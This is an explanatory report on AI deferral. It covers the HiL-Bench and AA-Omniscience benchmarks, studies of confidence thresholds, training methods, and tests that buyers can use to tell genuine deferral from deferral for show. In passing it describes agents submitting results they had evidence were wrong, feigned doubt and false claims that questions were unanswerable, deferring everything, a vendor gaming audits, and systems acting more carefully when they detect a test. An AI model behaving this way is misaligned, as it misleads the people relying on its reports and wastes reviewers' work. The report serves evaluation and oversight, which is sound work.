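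*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test where agents have to ask for help to succeed. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and evaluations, and announced the benchmark in April 2026. Half of its 300 tasks are in software engineering and half are in writing database queries. Experts hid three to five essential details in most tasks, making 1,131 gaps in all. About 42% of the gaps are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. In one task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of quick. In another, it has to give figures for northern California schools, but the schools named are in southern California.

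The agent can ask questions of a simulated colleague, played by a language model. If a question is about one of the missing details, the colleague supplies it. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Elfeki and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, but that at least one model usually solved when given all the details.

Many gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, found 63% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. A vendor that had its agent ask all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

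### Why asking about everything scores badly

Elfeki and colleagues score the agent's questions with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of questions that target a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps the agent resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, while Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that found the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%. An agent that asks too few questions also scores badly. If it asks only one and finds a gap, its precision is 100% but its recall is 20%, so its Ask-F1 is 33%.

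This stops an agent from earning a good score by asking its user many needless questions, but Ask-F1 ignores what questions and errors cost. If the first agent had asked 50 questions and found all five gaps, it would score 18%. The agent that asked five questions and missed one gap would still score 80%, although missing any gap ruins the task. If each question costs the customer $1 and a failed task costs $100, the first agent costs $50 and the second costs $105. A customer whose errors are expensive might therefore reasonably prefer the agent with the lower score.

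The next table gives the share of tasks that four models solved in at least one of three tries, first with all the details and then when they had to decide what to ask.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 87% | 5% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | Database | 86% | 17% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 34% | 52.7% |
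| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 38% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 72% | 3% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | Software | 64% | 2% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 88% | 7% | 41.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 12% | 28.2% |

When models had to ask for the missing details, the best result was 38%, less than half of what the same model achieved with all the details. The models could do the work when they had the details, so most of the drop comes from not asking the right questions, though some may come from failing to use the answers.

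Counting the questions each model asked would not have shown which was best. On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task and resolved 60% of the gaps, while Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 and resolved 62%.

Competence awareness also requires a system to act when it notices a problem. Elfeki and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures by type. In 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on database tasks, Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In 8 of those, it had clear evidence that its result was wrong and could have asked for help, but it submitted the result anyway.

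### Newer agents on the same test

Those models are now several generations old, and current ones do much better. In December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranked Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 80%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77%. GPT-6 Astra had 65%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 38%. The ranking doesn't label this score, but it appears to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three tries, because GPT-5.3-Codex's 4% matches its combined pass rate in the paper and not its combined Ask-F1 of 28%. Some older models score higher in the ranking than in the paper, so comparing models within the ranking is safer.

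Almost none of these tasks can be solved by guessing, so the leading agents must now be asking the right questions in most of them. This is a large improvement in under a year. But the score allows three tries, which makes an agent look more reliable than it is. An agent with a 40% chance of solving each task on each independent try would solve about 78% of them at least once, but a customer usually wants the job done the first time. The score also doesn't count needless questions. The newest models with an Ask-F1 in the paper include GPT-5.5, at 53%, and Claude Opus 4.7, at 42%, and both are well behind the leaders in the ranking.

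### How confident a model has to be before it acts

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who derived the deferral threshold described earlier, also measured the thresholds that language models use when nobody sets one. They gave eight models yes-or-no prediction tasks based on records of human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, a lender would approve a loan, or readers would call a comment toxic. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person.

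The prompts included a hint about how accurate the prediction was likely to be, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. By comparing cases with different hints, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half its cases, which they call the model's implicit threshold. The last column below shows how serious an error would have to be for that threshold to make sense, calculated with the earlier formula.

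| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | About 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | About 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | About 5 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | About 7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | About 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | About 12 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

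A threshold over 100% means that, according to the straight line fitted to the model's results, it would defer more than half its cases even if it were always right. The models weren't given the cost of errors or reviews in this part of the experiment, so most of these thresholds would suit some customer. But customers don't choose the threshold they get, and they can't predict it from the model's size or maker. The thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, which belong to the same family, differ by 38 percentage points.

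DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Mixtral 8x7B's inferred estimate was 97%, although no model's actual average was above 80%. It still escalated most of its cases because its threshold was so high. Frequent deferral therefore doesn't show that a system can judge its own accuracy, though a customer who saw such a cautious system might assume it does.

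Average confidence can mislead a customer too. GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, and its actual accuracy was 78%. But the estimate was 38 points too low in one group of loan cases and 27 points too high in one group of comments. A vendor could truthfully advertise that such a system's confidence matches its accuracy, even though the system would defer the wrong cases in both groups.

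This method infers confidence from behaviour, so a model that, for some other reason, escalated less when it had no hint would look overconfident. All eight models are far behind the best models of late 2026. The range of thresholds may have narrowed since, but a buyer can't assume it has.

### What happens when models know the costs

A vendor can improve these decisions without retraining the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should act only when its answer is more than 75% likely to be right. They also tried letting the models reason at greater length. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

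| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Knows the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Extra reasoning alone did not help Qwen because its predictions improved but it also escalated less. Giving it the costs of an error and a review hardly helped without the extra reasoning. Combining the two did help, which suggests that vendors should let customers state these costs, which only they know.

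### Scoring that gives credit for declining

Ordinary benchmarks reward guessing because "I don't know" earns no points. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in areas such as law, health and software, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. A model therefore raises its expected score by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Final scores range from −100 to 100.

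In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. It gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. If it had declined the questions it got wrong, it would have scored 79.

Scores have risen a lot since the benchmark's launch, when Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models were only slightly above zero. Ravikumar notes that just three of the first 36 models scored above zero. A revision in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy. The rise in scores doesn't measure progress in deferral alone, because a model can raise its score by learning more facts without getting better at recognising what it doesn't know.

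To isolate that skill, Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest at 4%. This measure has the opposite weakness, because a model can do well by declining almost everything. A model that answers 5 questions in 100 correctly, gets 1 wrong and declines 94 has a hallucination rate of about 1%, but few customers would want to buy it. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, came third with 8%, and the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B came first in an earlier ranking with 1%.

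The main score avoids that problem, but it assumes a fixed penalty for errors. A model that got 60 of 100 questions right, got 1 wrong and declined 39 would score 59, which is lower than Claude Fable 5.2's score. But for a customer whose errors cost ten times as much as a review, that model's errors and reviews would cost as much as 49 reviews per 100 questions, compared with about 129 for Claude Fable 5.2. A leaderboard that let buyers enter their own costs would be more useful than any fixed penalty.

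Ravikumar distinguishes a model that declines because its confidence is low from one that refuses because a safety rule forbids the answer, and wants benchmarks to score safety refusals separately. Ravikumar also wants benchmarks to report abstention rates and calibration alongside accuracy.

### Training systems to defer

Developers commonly train models for mathematics and coding by rewarding only right answers. Some add a penalty when the model's stated confidence doesn't match the result, which improves calibration but doesn't directly train the model to rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence, as deferral requires. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, reward this ranking. Their method sorts a batch of the model's answers by stated confidence and gives more weight to the more confident ones. It adds an answer's weight to the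 reward if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong, so the most confident mistakes reduce the reward most. They report a better trade-off between risk and coverage than with either of the other methods, including on kinds of tasks not covered in training.

Training can also teach an agent when to ask. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 120 tasks in each of two areas, databases and software. They added 0.3 to its reward for each useful question, subtracted 0.1 for each useless one, and gave a bonus at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Even without the bonus, asking raised the expected reward if the question had more than a one-in-four chance of being useful, so the developers' choice of rewards affected how readily the model would interrupt someone. *HiL-Bench*, a post announcing the work, reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28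 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking about software. The tests used only 30 new tasks in each area, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the improvement across areas suggests that the model learned more than a list of things to ask about.

Other training has produced high scores without teaching the model to judge its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read a hint about its accuracy, calculate the expected cost of acting and decide whether to defer. With the original wording of the costs, it made the right choice essentially every time, even for film recommendations, which it had not trained on. Without the hint, it was right only about 84% of the time, and between 48% and 68% of the time when an error cost four times as much as a review. The model still did the arithmetic correctly,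 but it made up the accuracy figure.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small model that can pass its work to a stronger one partway through an answer. Shaikh proves that the avoidable loss depends on how accurately the small model estimates its own success, and concludes that improving this estimate matters more than refining the rule that uses it. The evidence from real models is thin so far. In a test with two small coding models, two of three predictions held up.

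In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried two ways to improve the estimate. One was to train Qwen3-14B itself, rewarding right answers, penalizing wrong ones and doing neither when it declined. The results varied too much between runs to show a gain. This may be because the method compares several responses to the same question. If the model never declines, every response gets the same deduction for answering, so the deduction cancels out in the comparison.

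The other approach left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate copy to judge whether each answer was right. Compared with using the original model's own confidence, this raised the share of questions answered on a trivia set from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. But on a second set of questions, 43% of the answers it let through were wrong, and the system would have scored better by declining everything. A vendor's results on its own test questions may therefore not carry over to a customer's questions.

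Three training runs for the judge took less than two hours in total on one machine, and preparing the answers beforehand took slightly less time. For a large vendor, at least, computing costs are not a good reason not to try. Bad deferral is partly a technical problem, since nobody has shown that these gains extend to every kind of question, and partly a result of what developers choose to reward.

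Scale's ranking may already be changing that choice. Anthropic's score doubled between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2, though Scale doesn't report how much of this came from training agents to ask. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. That would make the scores a worse guide to how the agents behave elsewhere, but it would also suggest that developers work on deferral when a public ranking measures it.

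## Testing whether deferral reflects competence or is for show

An evaluator working for a buyer can test how well a product defers on the buyer's own cases, which a public ranking can't establish. The evaluator can change the cases, change the information the system has about its audience or reward, check the answers it withheld, and check the people who receive the deferred cases.

These tests measure whether a system defers when it would otherwise make a mistake. A system can fail them because nobody trained it to do better, so failure doesn't prove that the vendor was dishonest. Evidence about the vendor's intentions would have to come from elsewhere, such as internal documents.

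### Paired cases

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to decide refund requests. The evaluator writes 100 requests in which the delivery record supports the customer's story, then a second version of each in which the record contradicts it. The evaluator then copies all 200 and adds a sentence to each copy saying that the customer was recently in hospital, which is irrelevant to the refund. The deferral rates below are invented to illustrate two possible results.

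| Requests (100 of each kind) | System D defers | System E defers |
|---|---|---|
| Records agree | 4% | 5% |
| Records agree, hospital stay mentioned | 6% | 58% |
| Records conflict | 60% | 9% |
| Records conflict, hospital stay mentioned | 62% | 60% |
| All 400 requests | 33% | 33% |

Conflicting records raise System D's deferral rate by 56 percentage points, and the hospital stay raises it by 2. For System E, conflicting records add about 3 points and the hospital stay adds 52. System E is reacting to a topic that sounds sensitive. Its queue of deferred cases is as long as System D's and might look more responsible, because about nine in ten of those cases mention illness. With 100 requests of each kind, a gap of 15 points or more between two rows is unlikely to be due to chance.

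Refund size would be a trickier cue to test, because a mistake on a large refund costs the shop more. A system that defers correctly should therefore refer large refund requests to a human more readily. The evaluator can still test this cue by comparing easy and hard requests for the same amount, or by telling the system that every mistake costs the shop the same.

The harder versions must also be harder for the AI. Conflicting records might confuse a person but not the AI, in which case deferring those requests would waste the reviewers' time. The evaluator can check this by switching off deferral, collecting an answer to every request and counting the errors.

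Ordinary questions don't come in matched pairs, but a statistical model can serve a similar purpose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a language model's confidence and the question's difficulty to predict when the language model will abstain, then adds numerical summaries of the question's content. If those summaries explained the abstentions better than confidence did, the language model would probably be matching patterns in the questions rather than judging what it knows.

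The answer format has to stay the same throughout a test of deferral, because the options offered can trigger deferral by themselves. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models true-or-false logic questions, then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. Offering an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" as the third option had nearly the same effect. A vendor could probably raise a product's deferral rate just by adding a "not sure" option to its instructions.

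Models' confidence ratings also depend on the format of the question. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), models rated their confidence in their own code, and the same code could get a different assessment depending on whether the question asked for a percentage or a category. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' ratings changed less when the request was reworded.

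A vendor that learned about the refund test could add a rule that defers every request with conflicting records. If the system often gets those requests wrong, the rule is useful and the vendor deserves credit. But the rule wouldn't help with requests that are hard for other reasons, such as an ambiguous returns policy. The evaluator therefore needs to test several kinds of difficulty and should keep the test pairs private.

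### Changing the audience or the reward

In the next test, the evaluator keeps the cases identical and changes only the surrounding instructions. The evaluator tells the system in one version that a compliance officer will read the conversation, and in another that the sales team will count how many cases it resolves. A third version mentions neither. The costs of errors and reviews are the same in all three, so a competent system should report the same confidence and defer the same cases. A system that defers for show would express more doubt when told that a compliance officer will read the conversation.

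If the evaluator makes the consequences of an error worse, the system should defer more often, but its stated confidence should stay the same because the chance that an answer is right hasn't changed.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ran this second test. Models gained a point for a right answer, got nothing for declining, and lost a stated number of points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, only when it is at least 99% confident. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence hardly changed, as it should, but they also kept answering almost every question. On a set of very hard expert questions, all ten models in the main comparison had negative average scores at high penalties, so they would have done better to decline every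 question.

Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions and applied the right threshold to their stated confidence. This raised all ten scores, but all stayed below zero, partly because the models were overconfident. A buyer may therefore do better with a product that reports its confidence and lets the buyer's software decide when to defer.

One of the ten models, GPT-5-mini, made better decisions in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment once they told it the costs. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, so an evaluator can't assume that a result on one set of questions will hold on another. All ten models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

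There is less evidence on praise. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), a small OpenAI model answered mathematics questions under two sets of instructions, one that rewarded hedging when uncertain and one that rewarded confident, concise answers. It hedged in three or four of 24 runs (12.5% to 16.7%) under the first and in one of 24 (4.2%) under the second. The direction is plausible, but a buyer would need far more runs before rejecting a product over such a difference. In the Confidence Game experiment, however, a model's overconfidence doubled when it had fees to earn, so the effect can be large.

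The evaluator has to change one thing at a time. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that an insistent user raised one model's abstention rate by 41 points when the evidence was neutral. But the insistent message also asked the model to confirm a claim, and a model that can't confirm a claim may reply that it can't answer. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the pressure from the effect of the request.

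*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) uses a more careful design, in which the same alternative answer is suggested neutrally, as the user's opinion, or as the opinion of an attending physician or senior economist. Even with this design, a system might reasonably change its answer, because an expert's opinion is evidence about the answer. To test only the effect of an audience, the evaluator should tell the system who is reading but not what that person thinks.

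An evaluator with access to a model's internal probabilities can compare them with the confidence the model states. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding cues about attitude to the prompt raised three small models' stated confidence and weakened its connection to their internal probabilities. An evaluator without that access could ask the model to place bets. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study with fictional money, predictions backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, while those with tiny bets were right much less often. If a model keeps expressing doubt about answers on which it bets heavily, its doubt may be for show.

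A product could pass every version of the audience test by reporting 80% confidence in every case. Steady confidence is therefore good evidence only if the system also reports lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The vendor might also remove any mention of the audience before the prompt reaches the model, which would be a real improvement if it did the same for customers.

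### Auditing the deferred cases

The most direct check is to find out what the system would have answered on the cases it deferred. The evaluator also needs a reliable judgement of whether each answer was right.

A system can defer correctly even if most of the answers it defers would have been right. In the first comparison, where the deferral threshold was 90%, System A was right on 60% of the cases it deferred, and System B, which deferred at random, was right on 90%. A third system that would have been right on 196 of the 200 cases it deferred, or 98%, would be choosing cases that are easier than average. At the same prices, the customer would pay 200 for those reviews and save only 40, even if the reviewers were perfect.

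That result would show that the system's doubt was misplaced or feigned, but the evaluator should first exclude cases that went to a person for another reason. The customer may have asked for a person, the law may require one, or a mistake could have had unusually serious consequences.

An average can also hide poor choices about which cases to defer. A system that deferred 100 cases it would almost always get right and 100 it would usually get wrong could have the same 60% average accuracy on deferred cases as System A. Breaking the results down by topic, stated confidence and type of customer would show which deferrals were unnecessary.

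Ling and colleagues did an audit of this kind by taking the questions that models had answered with "Unknown" and asking them again without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer but said they couldn't. That may be true of many questions, but the models had averaged about 79% on the full set, so the questions they declined were harder than usual. Declining them would be right for a customer whose errors cost more than about three times as much as a review.

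The researchers also asked the models why they had abstained. In at least 94.6% of cases, the models described the question as objectively unanswerable, although every question had an answer. Evaluators should therefore give little weight to a system's explanation of why it deferred.

A vendor could game the audit by having its system produce worse answers on the cases it defers, which would make the deferrals look justified. To prevent this, the evaluator can require the system to record its answer before it decides whether to defer. The evaluator can also resubmit some deferred cases with deferral switched off.

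### Checking calibration without seeing the model

A vendor may refuse to let an outsider inspect its model. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check the model anyway. The paper is motivated by a more serious abuse than merely appearing careful. An institution could make its model report low confidence about people the institution wants to disadvantage, then present the resulting delays and extra demands as caution. The model's accuracy could stay the same, so an audit of accuracy alone would miss the abuse.

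Their method looks for cases on which the model reports low confidence but is nearly always right. The check uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove a statement without revealing anything else. It works in four steps:

1. The provider commits to a particular model, so it can't substitute another one during the check.
2. It runs the model on a set of reference cases with known answers and proves that the outputs came from that model.
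3. It sorts the answers into bands by confidence and proves that the gap between confidence and accuracy in every band is below an agreed limit.
4. The auditor learns whether the model passed, but not how it works.

Checking every band matters because an average can hide a problem that affects few cases. In a test on loan data, Rabanser and colleagues altered a model's confidence on about 2% of cases. Its accuracy barely changed, and its average calibration error rose only from 0.9% to 2.9%. But in the affected band, confidence and accuracy differed by about 11 points.

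The result depends on who chooses the reference cases. A provider that supplies its own could leave out cases where its model behaves badly. An auditor's private set is harder to manipulate but costs more to collect, and it will also miss the problem if it contains too few affected cases. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to investigate. It doesn't prove intent, because models can be badly calibrated by accident.

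The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan model and an estimated 333 seconds for an image model, so 1,000 reference cases would take about seven minutes for the loan model and almost four days for the image model. Large language models are far bigger than either, so buyers of most AI agents will probably need ordinary access under a confidentiality agreement instead.

A calibration check alone isn't enough, because a system could pass it by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence on every case. The buyer also has to confirm that the product uses the checked score to decide which cases to defer.

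### Testing the reviewers

Kasneci and Kasneci argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (2026) that human review can exist in name while reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it. An evaluator can test for this by planting known errors among the deferred cases and tracking what happens to each one. Effective reviewers correct most of the errors, leave correct answers unchanged and take longer over difficult cases, while reviewers who are there for show approve nearly everything at the same speed.

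Airports have the most experience with planted errors, because they add fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed the responses of 728 screeners to about 1.2 million planted images at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who spotted more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the planted images are a useful measure. But screeners scored higher on the planted images than in the covert tests, where they caught 79% of the items. A company should likewise expect its reviewers to miss a larger share of real errors than of planted ones.

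Part of the reason may be that some planted images look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. After correcting for how they chose the images, they estimated that 34% contained visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a threat where no terrorist would hide it. The effect on scores seems small. The same researchers estimated in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025) that without badly aligned threats, the share of planted images that screeners missed would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

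Familiarity may be a bigger problem. Buser and colleagues found that scores rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved, had seen the same images before, or both. As more screeners scored near the maximum, it became harder to tell them apart. A basic comparison required about 93 planted images per screener in the first six months and 189 in the last six. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

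A buyer needs fewer planted errors to measure how well a whole team performs. If reviewers correct 80 of 100 planted errors, the team's true rate is probably between about 72% and 88%. Decisions about individual reviewers, such as requiring more training, need far more evidence. Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard for these decisions, and meeting it took an average of 214 images per screener.

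The best planted errors are probably mistakes the system has made before, because reviewers can't recognise them as planted by their style. They should include missing information as well as false statements. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the clinician has to notice what is missing. It also cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, so a hospital whose doctors approve similar notes in ten seconds should find out why.

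The evaluator should also plant correct answers that look suspicious, to measure how often reviewers overturn them. The airport data can't show this, because the system recorded only total rejections, many of which were for ordinary violations such as oversized liquids.

Time per case is a useful measure, but a reviewer can fake it by leaving a screen open. A test of the reviewer's authority is harder to fake. When a reviewer overrides a planted error, the evaluator can check whether the customer would have received the corrected result or whether a manager or other software would have restored the original.

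A vendor could prepare for the test by warning its reviewers or assigning its best people that week. Planting errors without notice over several months makes this difficult. The company also needs a way to withdraw each planted error before it affects a customer. At airports, the planted image disappears once a screener flags it, and the screener inspects the bag again.

An AI that chooses well which cases to defer may make the reviewers' job easier. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, which is one reason airports plant fake threats. Errors are four times as common in System A's queue as in System C's, so System A's reviewers have more reason to stay alert.

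### Turning the tests into acceptance terms

A buyer needs to know whether the AI and its reviewers together are reliable enough, and how much review that takes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), a procedure for finding out. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which would benefit if buyers demanded more evaluations.

The buyer first sets a target for the share of cases that end with the right result. An evaluator runs the agent on cases with known answers and uses half of them to find the deferral threshold that meets the target with the least human review. The evaluator then freezes the threshold and applies it to the other half. The product qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate on that half is above the target, because a rate just above the target could be due to chance.

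Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The target was 76%. The table shows four of the results.

| System | Cases sent to a person | Estimated success with review | Lower bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Qualified |
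| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Qualified |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Did not qualify |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Qualified only by deferring everything |

Working alone, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But Claude's confidence predicted its mistakes better, so it needed about a quarter less human review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold short of full review met the requirement. Customers reading a vendor's website might see Gemini's 100% human review as the most careful arrangement of the four.

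These figures assume that reviewers get 90% of the deferred cases right, which nobody measured. Chatrath and colleagues therefore also report the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still qualify. For Claude Sonnet 5, it is 67.7%. If Claude was as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, it was already right on about 46% of those it deferred. Even if reviewers spoiled no right answers, they would then have to correct about 40% of its errors to reach 67.7%, and about 82% to reach 90%. In a very different task, programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed less than half that share of hidden defects. The 90% assumption looks generous enough that a buyer should test it with planted errors.

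A buyer could adapt the procedure into terms like these. The numbers are examples for a product like System A.

| Contract term | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The test result applies only to a named version of the model, its instructions and its tools | Replacing the product with a cheaper version after the test |
| With 95% confidence, no more than 5% of unreviewed answers are wrong | Passing because of a lucky sample |
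| No more than 25% of cases go to a person | Passing by deferring everything |
| Reviewers correct at least 70% of planted errors and overturn at most 2% of right answers | Counting approvals as oversight |
| The system records its answer before deferring, and the buyer can see it | Hiding misplaced or feigned doubt |
| The buyer checks a random sample of unreviewed live cases every quarter | Performing well only during tests |
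| The vendor pays a set amount if the product misses a target | Profiting from errors the buyer finds |

If the buyer's own staff do the reviewing, the buyer would be responsible for the fourth term.

The sample size determines how strict the second term can be. If an evaluator checked 375 unreviewed answers and found nine errors, the measured error rate would be 2.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.2%. The product would therefore meet a 5% limit but not a 3% limit. Confirming the 3% limit at the same error rate would take about 2,000 answers.

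### Running the tests and keeping them honest

The vendor knows the product best but shouldn't choose the test cases, because it could choose those on which its system does well. In UK airports, the people tested on spotting planted threats don't write the test. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes how the company has supported the country's regulated programme for more than 20 years, including by creating and managing the threat images. This is the contractor's own account, but separating the roles is sensible. For AI products, the buyer, an independent laboratory or an insurer could choose the test cases.

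Most of these tests don't require access to the model's internals. A buyer can run the paired cases and changes of audience just by submitting cases, while the deferral audit requires the unused answers. The buyer should secure both kinds of access in the contract, because a vendor has little reason to grant them after the sale.

The main cost of testing is labelling the cases, which means finding out which answers are right. At the prices in the earlier comparison, labelling a set of 750 cases would cost 750 if each label cost as much as a review. Choosing System A over System B saves 600 per 1,000 cases, so the savings would cover the labels after 1,250 cases, or after 6,250 if each label cost five times as much. A small business may never handle that many cases, so it would have to share a test with similar companies or rely on a published one.

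Results also go out of date. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a system can be safe in static tests but become unsafe as its memory, software and surroundings change. Under READY's rules, the evaluator can recalculate from the existing records if only the buyer's costs or target change. If the definition of success changes, the evaluator can rescore the old runs, provided they contain the necessary information. If the model, its tools or the mix of cases changes materially, the evaluator has to run the agent again. Rerunning the agent would be expensive if the vendor updated its model every month, so the buyer might agree to a short test for each update and a full one once a year.

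Vendors will also train their products to pass these tests. Private test sets help, but each use reveals something about them, especially if the cases run on the vendor's servers, so the evaluator should retire old cases and add new ones. A system might also recognise an artificial test and behave more carefully than usual.

Sampling live cases avoids much of this problem, because the system handles them before anyone chooses which ones to check. Each month, the buyer can draw a random sample from both the deferred and the unreviewed cases and have experts judge the answers. A vendor can't prepare for particular cases, so the surest way to pass is to build a system that detects when it is likely to be wrong. Sampling can be difficult, though, when results are slow, as with loans, or when customers' privacy is at stake.
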